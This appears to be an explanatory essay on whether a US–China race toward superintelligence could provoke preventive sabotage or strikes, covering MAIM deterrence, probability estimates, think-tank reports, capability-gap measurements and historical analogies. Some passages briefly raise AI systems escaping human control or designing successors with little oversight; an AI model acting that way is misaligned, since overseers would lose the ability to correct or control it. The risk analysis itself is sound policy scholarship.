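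Later work has not settled the disagreement at the workshop. Geist sided with the sceptics on technical grounds in a 2023 book. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help the side searching for weapons but also the side hiding them, for instance by creating convincing false images or controlling underwater drones that imitate submarines. It thinks any lead in this contest may be brief and hard to measure. That uncertainty could encourage an arms race but also discourage a first strike, since neither side would be sure where the other's weapons were.

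There is still very little direct evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* judges that states' use of AI in their nuclear forces is too new for its effects to be assessed empirically. It also notes that people often overestimate new technologies and underestimate them once they have improved. If AI follows that pattern, fear of a wonder weapon could peak well before anyone can build one. Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI, but recognises that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

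Even a badly frightened government would have to consider its opponent's nuclear weapons before attacking. Mueller expects those weapons to discourage large attacks on American or Chinese AI infrastructure, since crippling either country's AI industry would take much more than a few strikes with low casualties. But he is sure that some attacks would be limited or ambiguous enough to carry little risk of a nuclear response, and that neither side is likely to know beforehand exactly which attacks would provoke one.

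## Who would strike, the state behind or the state ahead?

Either side in an AI race could have a reason to attempt limited or deniable attacks, which nuclear weapons may not deter. Most of the argument so far has been about the state that is behind.

### The case that the state behind attacks

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known version of this case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They predict that rivals will sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They call the expected standoff MAIM.

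If a state is about to build superintelligence by itself, Hendrycks and colleagues expect its rivals to act before it finishes, because their survival is in danger whether or not the state keeps control of the system. An uncontrolled system may threaten everybody, while a state that keeps control may be as far above its rivals as the Conquistadors were above the Aztecs. The rivals' methods would range from covertly spoiling training runs to physically damaging AI infrastructure.

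Fearon's account of preventive war leaves out the danger that a state could lose control of its AI. A promise that the rival could not break would solve the commitment problem he describes, but it would not protect anyone from an accident. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that even a state's allies would have reason for grave concern if it let AI systems design their successors with almost no human oversight.

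Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. That year a commission that advises the US Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The case for racing to build AGI assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argued that if Washington reasons this way, Beijing and Moscow should too, and they would see an American project as a threat to their existence.

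In their view, a state could race without a serious risk of war only in three situations:

- Its rivals don't understand how important superintelligence is, which contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed.
- It can keep the project secret, which is unlikely because of the project's size.
- Its rivals think they can win, which requires a close race that the state itself might lose.

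The last of these is a large exception. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, critics of MAIM have pointed out that American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart. If China expects to catch up, it has little reason to start a war over the gap, so the argument applies best when one state is far ahead.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack even a nuclear power because the attack could be limited, using cyber operations or conventional weapons. Both sides would want to avoid nuclear war, so nuclear retaliation would not be certain, and a government might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. However, in this scenario the attacked government thinks superintelligence is worth a very dangerous race. It would presumably be furious at losing its chance at superintelligence, and might not treat the attack as limited.

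Katzke and Futerman don't claim their assumptions are true. Someone who agrees with Fearon that AI probably can't defeat nuclear deterrence can reject both the case for the race and the case for the attack.

### Three premises and their odds

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the MAIM argument into three premises and gives his own rough probability for each. He uses China as the state behind and the United States as the leader:

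1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent). This means that either the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power.
2. If China expects this, it will take hostile action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If China does this, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

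Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that threats or attacks slow American AI down, which is different from the chance of an attack. The first two alone give a 42 per cent chance of hostile action that works, and the three together imply about a 17 per cent chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China acts and the United States refuses to back down. Hostile action here includes cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, and Delaney thinks each step towards missiles and nuclear weapons is much less likely than the one before.

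These are one analyst's judgements. The total would be 15 per cent if each were 10 points lower and 39 per cent if each were 10 points higher.

Whether China would expect to be disempowered depends partly on the speed of AI progress. China might not notice very fast progress in time, while slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks that a takeoff lasting months or years would give China time to notice, especially since American developers are unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. The strongest reason to doubt that China would expect to be disempowered is that even superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than influential Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Even a government with excellent spies could fail to predict what an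 unprecedented technology would do.

If China did expect to be disempowered, it would have a strong motive to act, because it could not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty afterwards. Delaney considers whether the United States could solve this by building a rule into its AI systems that forbids them to help overthrow foreign governments and makes them block any attempt to build AI without the rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint. He also points out that even if the United States had the power to crush China, doing so would reduce its trade and divert resources from its own growth.

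The main argument against Chinese action is fear of escalation. If China fired long-range missiles with conventional warheads, the United States might not be able to tell that they weren't nuclear. China also has no obvious moment to act, because the United States could expand its computing power in small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war. States already tolerate some cyberattacks, but missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would be far outside normal behaviour. Delaney thinks this restraint could weaken quickly, particularly if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

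Washington might give way, since Delaney expects American voters to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. If China were frightened enough to attack, it might also agree to limit its own AI development, which would make a deal easier to accept. But American hawks might treat any concession as weakness, and officials who remember China's many empty "final warnings" might assume it was bluffing. The United States might also continue developing AI in protected or dispersed facilities.

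Delaney treats the premises as largely independent but recognises that China's decision depends on what it expects the United States to do. This matters for the 17 per cent figure because China would be less likely to attack if it knew the United States would fight, and the United States would be more likely to negotiate beforehand if it knew China was serious. The worst outcome therefore mostly requires at least one government to misjudge the other, which is the problem of private information that Fearon described.

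Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because Russia has no realistic chance of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models.

### Does the threat of sabotage deter or provoke?

A state that threatens sabotage hopes it won't have to carry it out. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that such a threat would stop anyone. They write, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state which halts its own programme bears "essentially the same costs" as one whose programme is wrecked by a rival, since both lose the programme.

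Suppose superintelligence is worth V to a state, sabotage would succeed with probability s, and successful sabotage would cause a loss of k on top of the loss of the programme. The state gets nothing if it stops and can expect (1 − s)V − sk if it continues, so continuing is better whenever (1 − s)V is greater than sk. If k is zero, any chance that sabotage will fail is enough to make the state continue. To deter the state, k has to exceed a ninth of V if sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of working, and the whole of V if it has a 50 per cent chance.

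Some additional losses and risks are real, such as the billions a developer would have spent on ruined equipment and the danger that the conflict would spread. But a government that believes superintelligence would let it dominate the world will set V very high, so these losses and risks may not be enough to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival carries on, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection instead of research. Other states can also direct their threats at the most dangerous methods, especially an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on the next generation of AI. In the calculation, this would raise k for one route to superintelligence but not for safer routes. And if the rival protects its project and refuses to negotiate despite several warnings, the other states will have learned what it wants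 and can consider "sober next steps". That is a reasonable use of warnings, but it is also how a campaign of minor sabotage could turn into a war.

Rehman and colleagues also worried that the threat would provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent, because a government with poor intelligence might attack a project nowhere near superintelligence. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research with near paranoia for signs of the critical moment. He adds that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone struck could probably block any later attack. If so, the leader has a reason to hurry and its rival to strike early. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states seeing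 each other's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents admit.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but blame them on the race to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards early attacks even if MAIM had never been proposed. Their proposals to make the situation more orderly include agreed steps of escalation, talks about thresholds and eventually inspections. They also reject the charge that sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They say this describes the state trying to dominate everyone else, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence.

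Delaney's review separates two claims that both sides tend to treat as one: that states will sabotage each other's AI projects, and that they should base a system of deterrence on that sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply about escalation depends on the first claim being true. Clear rules could prevent some mistakes if governments would attack anyway, but a public doctrine of sabotage might give a harmful idea to governments that otherwise would not attack. Mazarr believes that neither Washington nor Beijing yet expects the kind of sudden defeat that would make such attacks attractive.

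The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't help MAIM much. Mazarr explains that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither gained by going first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM works differently. It needs no retaliation, and it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. But it also lacks what made nuclear crises calmer, which was that a state with a secure second-strike capability could wait. A state that relies on sabotaging a project in time may lose its chance if it waits too long.

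Waiting is even harder when nobody knows where the threshold is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* compares the proposal with established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to impose costs, and finds that it falls short. David Abecassis has argued that an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months or years according to most projections. They also think vague red lines can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

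That example is weaker than it looks, because America's rivals may have had no good reason to take down the grid in peacetime. MAIM requires a threat that would deter a government from pursuing something it badly wanted.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Deterrence through sabotage works only if each side's projects remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even want developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch their work and would have less need for missiles. Mazarr would instead protect and disperse AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to gain much from a first strike. In a very unequal race, however, a leader that can no longer be sabotaged may look even more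 threatening to those behind.

### The case that the state ahead attacks

In their RAND study, Burdette and Demelash judged war over AGI unlikely overall, but found that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The study examined three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action could lead to war. Its framework, as Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic quotes it in his newsletter Import AI, consists of four variables:

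- what kind of shift in the balance of power the state expects
- how effective the different ways of preventing it would be
- what each of them would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

In this framework, a state is most likely to attack when it expects a large shift in power that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and thinks it could stop its decline by force without unacceptable losses. The authors judge the danger greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state to develop AGI to keep its advantage.

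According to Clark, experts may make an attack more likely if they persuade politicians that AI will be enormously powerful, but the alternative is to leave politicians ignorant of something very important.

The finding about monopolies only ranks the two kinds of war by likelihood, so it would still hold if both were extremely unlikely. It also fits with Delaney's much higher numbers, because he counts successful cyberattacks and covert sabotage, most of which would not start a war. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of the study, keeps the ranking but applies it to "preventive attacks" instead of "preventive war".

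The four variables suggest several reasons why a monopolist might be readier to attack. It already has AGI and knows what AGI can do, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast. Uncertainty about AGI can discourage leaders from taking great risks, although it can also add to the pressure to act, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. The monopolist would also be attacking a less advanced programme, possibly with AI that made its cyber operations more effective or its defences stronger. And it would gain more from a delay, because it would move further ahead while its victim rebuilt, whereas a state that set back the leader would still have to catch up.

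The earlier example from Fearon's model, with the same yearly income and discount factor, gives a rough test of this reasoning. Suppose the state behind has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, but will have only a 10 per cent chance once its rival gets AGI. The monopolist has a 90 per cent chance now and will have a 50 per cent chance once its rival catches up. Each can attack now or accept this year's full income and whatever follows.

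| State deciding whether to attack | Chance of winning now | What it expects from peace after this year | Attacks if war costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| State behind | 50% | nothing | 4 |
| Monopolist | 90% | nothing | 8 |
| Monopolist | 90% | half the income | 3.5 |

If both states expect to end up with nothing, the monopolist will accept a war twice as costly as the state behind will, because the monopolist is much more likely to win. But a state is unlikely to expect to end up with nothing just because it would lose its monopoly. If it thought it could keep half the income, peace would be worth 5.5 to it (1 this year, plus 0.9 × 5), and it would accept slightly lower war costs than the state behind would.

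A monopolist's decision therefore depends heavily on how bad it thinks parity would be. It can usually expect to survive as a great power after its rival catches up. The state behind may expect to be overthrown, which would make it willing to accept more risk than the table shows.

The claim that a monopolist would lose little by attacking is also true only if AGI reduces the damage the victim can do in return. If the victim has a secure nuclear arsenal, Fearon's objections to a disarming strike apply to a state with AGI as well. If the arsenal would still work, the cost of war could be far above every figure in the table, in which case neither state would attack. Attacking a country without nuclear weapons would probably be less dangerous for a monopolist, but that country is also less likely to be its main competitor.

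One attack might not preserve the monopoly. Rivals might steal the model instead of building their own, and several countries might be trying at once, so the monopolist could have to attack repeatedly. It could also try to stay ahead by restricting chip exports or speeding up its own research. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

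Even so, the possibility of a monopolist's attack could make the state behind more dangerous. A government that expects the winner of the race to bomb or sabotage everyone else's AGI projects cannot hope to catch up after losing, so it has more reason to attack before the race is over. To reassure that government, the leader would have to promise to let its rivals build their own AGI, which is a much bigger concession than promising not to invade them.

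## Does either the United States or China see a decisive lead today?

American companies make the most capable AI models, and by public measurements their Chinese competitors are several months behind. Neither government is behaving as though the other were about to gain a decisive advantage. That judgement is less certain for Beijing, because outsiders know its views mostly from published plans, state media and foreign analysts.

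### The gap between the best models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines test results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's estimate is similar. In April 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out, but that it still lagged behind the American frontier.

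CAISI has a stake in the result because its parent agency, NIST, considers it central to NIST's work on advancing American leadership in AI. This might tempt CAISI to make Chinese models look weak, but its estimate of DeepSeek's lag is only a month longer than Epoch's average.

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which users can't download, gives a shorter gap. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but some American companies release open-weight models too, and a Chinese developer could keep its best model closed.

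Over the same period, the average gap in the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so either four months or seven is a fair description of the gap.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains why such estimates vary. Developers release models weeks or months apart, so scores rise in jumps and two models rarely have the same score. Suppose an American company releases models that score 150 in January and 158 in July, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 152 in August. The Chinese model is seven months behind if the analyst counts from the last American model it beats, and one month behind if the analyst counts from the first American model that beats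 it. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 152 in mid-February, which gives a gap of about five and a half months. scaling01 prefers fitted lines like this, but they assume that progress between releases was smooth.

Some comparisons show almost no gap. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. This is consistent with the other figures, because a gap of that size could take anywhere from a few weeks to a year to close, depending on how fast scores on the test rise.

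These figures measure how well released models do in tests. They leave out unreleased models, and an intelligence explosion would probably begin with one of those. They also don't measure how well either country's armed forces use AI or how close any model is to AGI.

### Other kinds of lead

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, compares spending by the two countries' companies. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and four American companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan told the committee that the United States "would hold the decisive advantage" if computing power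 and the race to AGI were all that mattered.

He thinks electricity supply and the use of Chinese models matter too. In 2025 China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity, while American developers were warning of an electricity shortage. In four years China has built as much capacity as the whole American grid has. Developers around the world also build on Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap or free.

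In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) divide the AI industry into eight layers and compare China with the "G7+", a grouping built around the G7 democracies. They find the G7+ dominant in chips, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and slightly ahead in communications networks. They find China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. They rate the two sides as level in AI models.

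These comparisons are for a group of countries, so the United States alone would look weaker in some layers, notably chips, which it depends on Taiwan to make. Either government could easily conclude from these comparisons that it leads in what matters most.

China's position in models also depends partly on American ones. Chan describes how Chinese developers have trained their models on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation. He thinks this explains only some of their progress, since they have also made real innovations. But if American companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese developers would lose this help, and the Chinese government would find it harder to judge how far behind China was.

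### What Washington says about winning

President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is leading China and everyone else (quoted in Rendall et al.). His administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, which its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) described as "racing to and acquiring" the technology.

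Officials who talk this way clearly believe that the United States is ahead, but they may not believe that its lead will be decisive. "Winning" might mean selling most of the world's AI, having the best military AI or dominating every rival for good, and only the last would make the lead decisive. The administration also cites the race when it argues against regulating AI, saying that regulation could shrink the US lead. This gives its officials a political reason to describe the lead as both real and fragile.

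American policy suggests a weaker belief in a decisive lead than the slogans do. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. A government that expected a few months' lead to settle world politics permanently would be unlikely to let companies sell its rival the means of catching up. The United States might be doing so by mistake or under pressure from companies, but it has not organised its policy around that expectation.

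Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues compare this with past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats, though some of the people telling the story of a Chinese race probably believe it.

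### What Beijing seems to want

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. They want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, education and government. He cites a 2017 national plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative, which both aim to spread the use of AI across the economy. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about achieving AGI, but he says most of the industry cares more about efficiency, adoption, and robots and other machines. Chan does describe China's effort to become largely self-sufficient in chips as "Manhattan Project-like".

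Four months later, CNAS gave a more hedged answer in *Superpowers and AGI*. The report uses four "lenses", or interpretations of events in China, to judge how far China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that the truth is a messy and still-changing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

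The two accounts mostly agree. They differ partly in emphasis, since Chan describes the government's main goal and CNAS describes the direction of change. Rendall and colleagues also see no obvious Chinese attempt, "at any rate in public", to beat the United States to superintelligence. A government with such a project would have good reasons to hide it.

A bigger gap in this evidence is that it concerns what China wants to build, whereas a decision to attack would depend on what China fears the United States will build. A government can decide that AGI is a poor use of its own money and still be alarmed when a rival gets close to it. These accounts don't establish whether Chinese leaders expect American AI to subordinate them.

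China's response to American chip controls is the closest thing to evidence of how it behaves when it expects to fall behind. Chan says the controls shocked the Chinese leadership, which then made self-sufficiency in chips a priority, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls. China responded to a serious technological disadvantage by building its own industry, which is somewhat reassuring. But a chip shortage is a slow problem that China could hope to solve, and a rival on the verge of superintelligence might leave it no time for a similar effort.

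In 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS read as a sign of a possible retreat from China's long support for open-weight models. This could mean that the government has begun to see its best models as strategic assets. A retreat would also make Chinese progress harder for outsiders to measure, since much of what CAISI and Epoch know comes from models that anyone can download.

### The CNAS report and the bombing headlines

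*Superpowers and AGI* is the clearest recent example of American analysts discussing an attack on Chinese AI. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. The report uses what it calls "informed speculation" to describe what the United States and China would do if AGI were imminent or already existed. It does not predict whether or when AGI will arrive.

It divides the future into four phases:

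1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One of them is on the cusp of it.
3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

The trailing state's case for a preventive attack applies mainly in the second phase, and the monopolist's case for attacking applies mainly in the third. CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a clear moment or if nobody can observe it arriving. A government might then think it was still in the second phase when its rival had already reached the third, and attack too late to prevent that.

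One of the report's nine recommendations is that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes is thinking of a case in which China makes a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its work on robotics, that leaves the United States behind. At an event after publication, he said that American agencies, including the Defense Department, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify an intervention.

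The options range from diplomacy and espionage to sabotage and missile strikes. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that kinetic attacks would be "the most dangerous" option, with the greatest risk of escalation. Another recommendation is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. That would end a Chinese monopoly without destroying anything, although it would leave both countries with AGI.

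TechRadar's headline reduced all this to advice to bomb China from a "Former Obama Admin Official". Its article also wrongly says that the report treats AGI as inevitable. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, calls the strikes a "recommendation". The Chinese news site Guancha likewise reported in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres, and accused the think tank of pushing technological competition towards a hot war.

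These headlines are wrong about what CNAS recommended, since an exercise could well conclude that the United States should never strike. But they have some basis, because the report treats strikes, including strikes before China has AGI, as an option the government should study. Planning an attack also makes it easier to carry out, so a Chinese official who read the report closely might still worry.

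Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published an angry editorial in reply to the CNAS report. The editorial first says, accurately, that the report "openly discusses" strikes, but soon refers to what it means to "advocate" them. It calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also argues that the report is close to official policy, because Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House adviser on Asia, helped found CNAS, and because people move between think tanks and government. The editorial does not mention that the report also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI.

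Global Times calls the idea a "preemptive strike", although it would be a preventive one. Oddly, the word "preemptive" makes the strike sound more like self-defence.

The editorial says that China and the United States are nuclear powers and that the meaning of a strike on Chinese data centres therefore "needs no elaboration". This threat is vague about which attacks would bring a nuclear response, as Mueller's chapter would lead one to expect. The only danger the editorial discusses is American force. It presents the United States as trying to hold China back, and doesn't warn that American AI will overpower China. State media write for effect, so this is weak evidence of what the leadership privately thinks, but it fits the other signs that Beijing does not yet see a decisive American lead.

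The episode also shows how a belief about intentions can spread. CNAS published a proposal to study a question, and within about a week Chinese readers were hearing that Americans wanted to bomb them. Fearon's problem of private information usually concerns secrets, but readers could come away with a false idea of what this report proposed even though it was public.

### Disbelief in superintelligence as a protection

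Rendall and colleagues think that scepticism about superintelligence may make a preventive war less likely for now, and the worked example from Fearon's model is consistent with this. Such scepticism offers less protection against less drastic measures, such as stealing a model or quietly disrupting a data centre. A government with serious doubts about superintelligence might still take these steps, because it would lose little if its doubts proved justified.

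The idea of a race to AGI currently has more influence in the United States, which is ahead, than in China, which is behind. This matters because the state with more reason to fear a rival's lead seems to take AGI less seriously. That would change if China came to share the American view, or if a Chinese breakthrough put the United States behind. CNAS wants the government to rehearse the second case. Chinese scepticism also does not restrain a leading state that might attack to protect a monopoly.

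Rendall and colleagues don't consider disbelief good overall, because it also leads governments to neglect the danger that AI will escape human control. They argue that superintelligence can be worth worrying about even if it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. But officials who are convinced that an AI system could overpower its makers will probably also believe that a rival who kept control of it could overpower them.

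A visible intelligence explosion in a rival country would probably end this protection. Rendall and colleagues think the large role of AI coding agents in building new AI is arguably already an early sign of one. This has not produced a crisis so far, but faster progress might, particularly if a government learned about it from spies and could not tell how far it had gone.

American rhetoric could have the same effect without a breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. Chinese leaders who hear American officials say that the winner of AI wins everything may eventually believe them. They would then have to decide whether they could close a seven-month gap or had reason to fear it.

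CNAS recommends that the United States develop a way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Such monitoring could prevent false alarms, but it would also give policymakers concrete evidence if a rival really were close to superintelligence. They remain sceptical now because they lack that evidence.

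## What happened when states feared falling permanently behind?

Governments have feared before that a rival was pulling permanently ahead. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war, while the United States in the late 1950s and the Soviet Union in the early 1980s did not, though either could have started a much worse war. These cases are only analogies for AI, but historians can now read much of what the four governments said in private, which outsiders can't do for the American or Chinese government today.

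### Germany's fear of Russia before 1914

On 29 July 1914, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, the chief of the German General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, sent the chancellor a memorandum. He wanted Germany to mobilise against Russia and accepted that France would probably join the war. *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke, 1914), an edited publication of the memorandum, explains that he thought a two-front war was inevitable. Many military leaders shared his fatalism and believed that Germany's position had weakened steadily since the start of the century.

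Russia was in fact growing stronger. It had a much larger population than Germany, its industry was expanding, and it planned to finish a major enlargement of its army around 1917. Nobody can know whether it would have become too strong for Germany to resist, because the war helped bring down the Russian state that Moltke feared.

Moltke's case depended on both the forecast of decline and the belief that war was coming anyway. A government that is certain of war expects to suffer the losses sooner or later, so they no longer give it a reason to avoid fighting, and it only has to choose when to fight.

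Germany was partly responsible for its own decline. In an article excerpted in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, the historian Niall Ferguson argues that Germany could and should have spent more on defence before 1914, but that its fiscal structure and domestic politics prevented it. In Fearon's model a declining state can only fight or accept its decline, whereas Germany had enough wealth to slow its decline but lacked the political means to raise the money.

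Van Evera (1984) instead emphasises a "cult of the offensive". European armies glorified attack, and civilians assumed that the attacker had the advantage in war. People who believe this will think it dangerous to let an enemy mobilise first, whatever balance of power they expect in ten years. This explanation is closer to pre-emptive than to preventive war, but both motives could have been present in Berlin.

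Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but finds many parallels in the thinking of Russian and French leaders, according to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians. Two rival alliances can't both be losing ground to each other over the same period, so if both thought time was against them, at least one was probably wrong.

Germany's planning also made a limited war harder. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* describes how, in 1913, Moltke cancelled the army's plan for a main deployment in the east. After that, Germany could not fight Russia without fighting France first, so its fear of Russia's growth led it to invade Belgium and France.

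### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937. In July 1941 it occupied southern Indochina, from which its forces could threaten British Malaya and the oil-rich Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japanese assets on 26 July, which effectively cut off trade and oil. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Japan predicted that its fuel oil would run out in two years. To get the supply back, it would have had to renounce its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from China and Indochina.

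Roosevelt may not have planned such a complete embargo. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, State Department official Dean Acheson brought it about while the president was away, and Roosevelt let it stand on his return, apparently because he feared looking like an appeaser. If this is right, Washington applied the pressure that led to war without carefully considering how Japan would respond.

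Japan's planners concluded that they had to capture new supplies by the end of the year. They expected the United States to oppose a move on the Dutch East Indies, so they decided to cripple American naval and air power in the Pacific as they moved south.

Japan's leaders were right about the oil but much less realistic about what a war could achieve, although not all of them expected to win. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned the prime minister that he could promise success only for the first six months to a year. In *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton calls the decision to go to war on 1 December 1941 part of a "drama of national suicide". In the worked example from Fearon's model, a state that expects nothing from peace will fight even when war is worth very little to it, and Japan's leaders seem to have reasoned in roughly this way.

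The oil embargo doesn't fully explain Japan's decision to go to war. Before it began, Roosevelt described a "knock-out fight" among Japan's leaders over whether to attack Russia, attack southwards or wait. They wanted an empire as well as oil, and they could have ended the shortage by giving up territory they had conquered. Japan was also declining because the United States had deliberately restricted its supplies, whereas the usual theory of preventive war concerns a rival that is simply growing stronger.

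Each side also thought war was coming. Jeffrey Record, a strategist quoted in the Star-Advertiser, thinks the American campaign makes sense only as "weakening Japan in anticipation of inevitable war". By mid-1941, Japanese leaders had also concluded that war with the United States was inevitable.

### The missile gap

The United States had a similar fear with much less reason. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and a few weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, US intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and was perhaps even a crash effort (quoted in CIA, 1975). Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs.

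The size of the error is remarkable. Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* compares the forecasts with what the Soviet Union built:

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| US Air Force intelligence, late 1957, forecast for 1960 | 500 |
| CIA, early 1960, forecast for the end of 1960 | 36 |
| CIA, early 1960, forecast for mid-1961 | 100 |
| Actually deployed by the end of 1960 | 2 |

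The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union, and never had fewer than the Soviets during the supposed missile gap. American analysts took years to agree on this. According to Weapons and Warfare, the September 1961 estimate cut the number of operational Soviet missiles from 140–200 to 10–25. That was still too high, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four.

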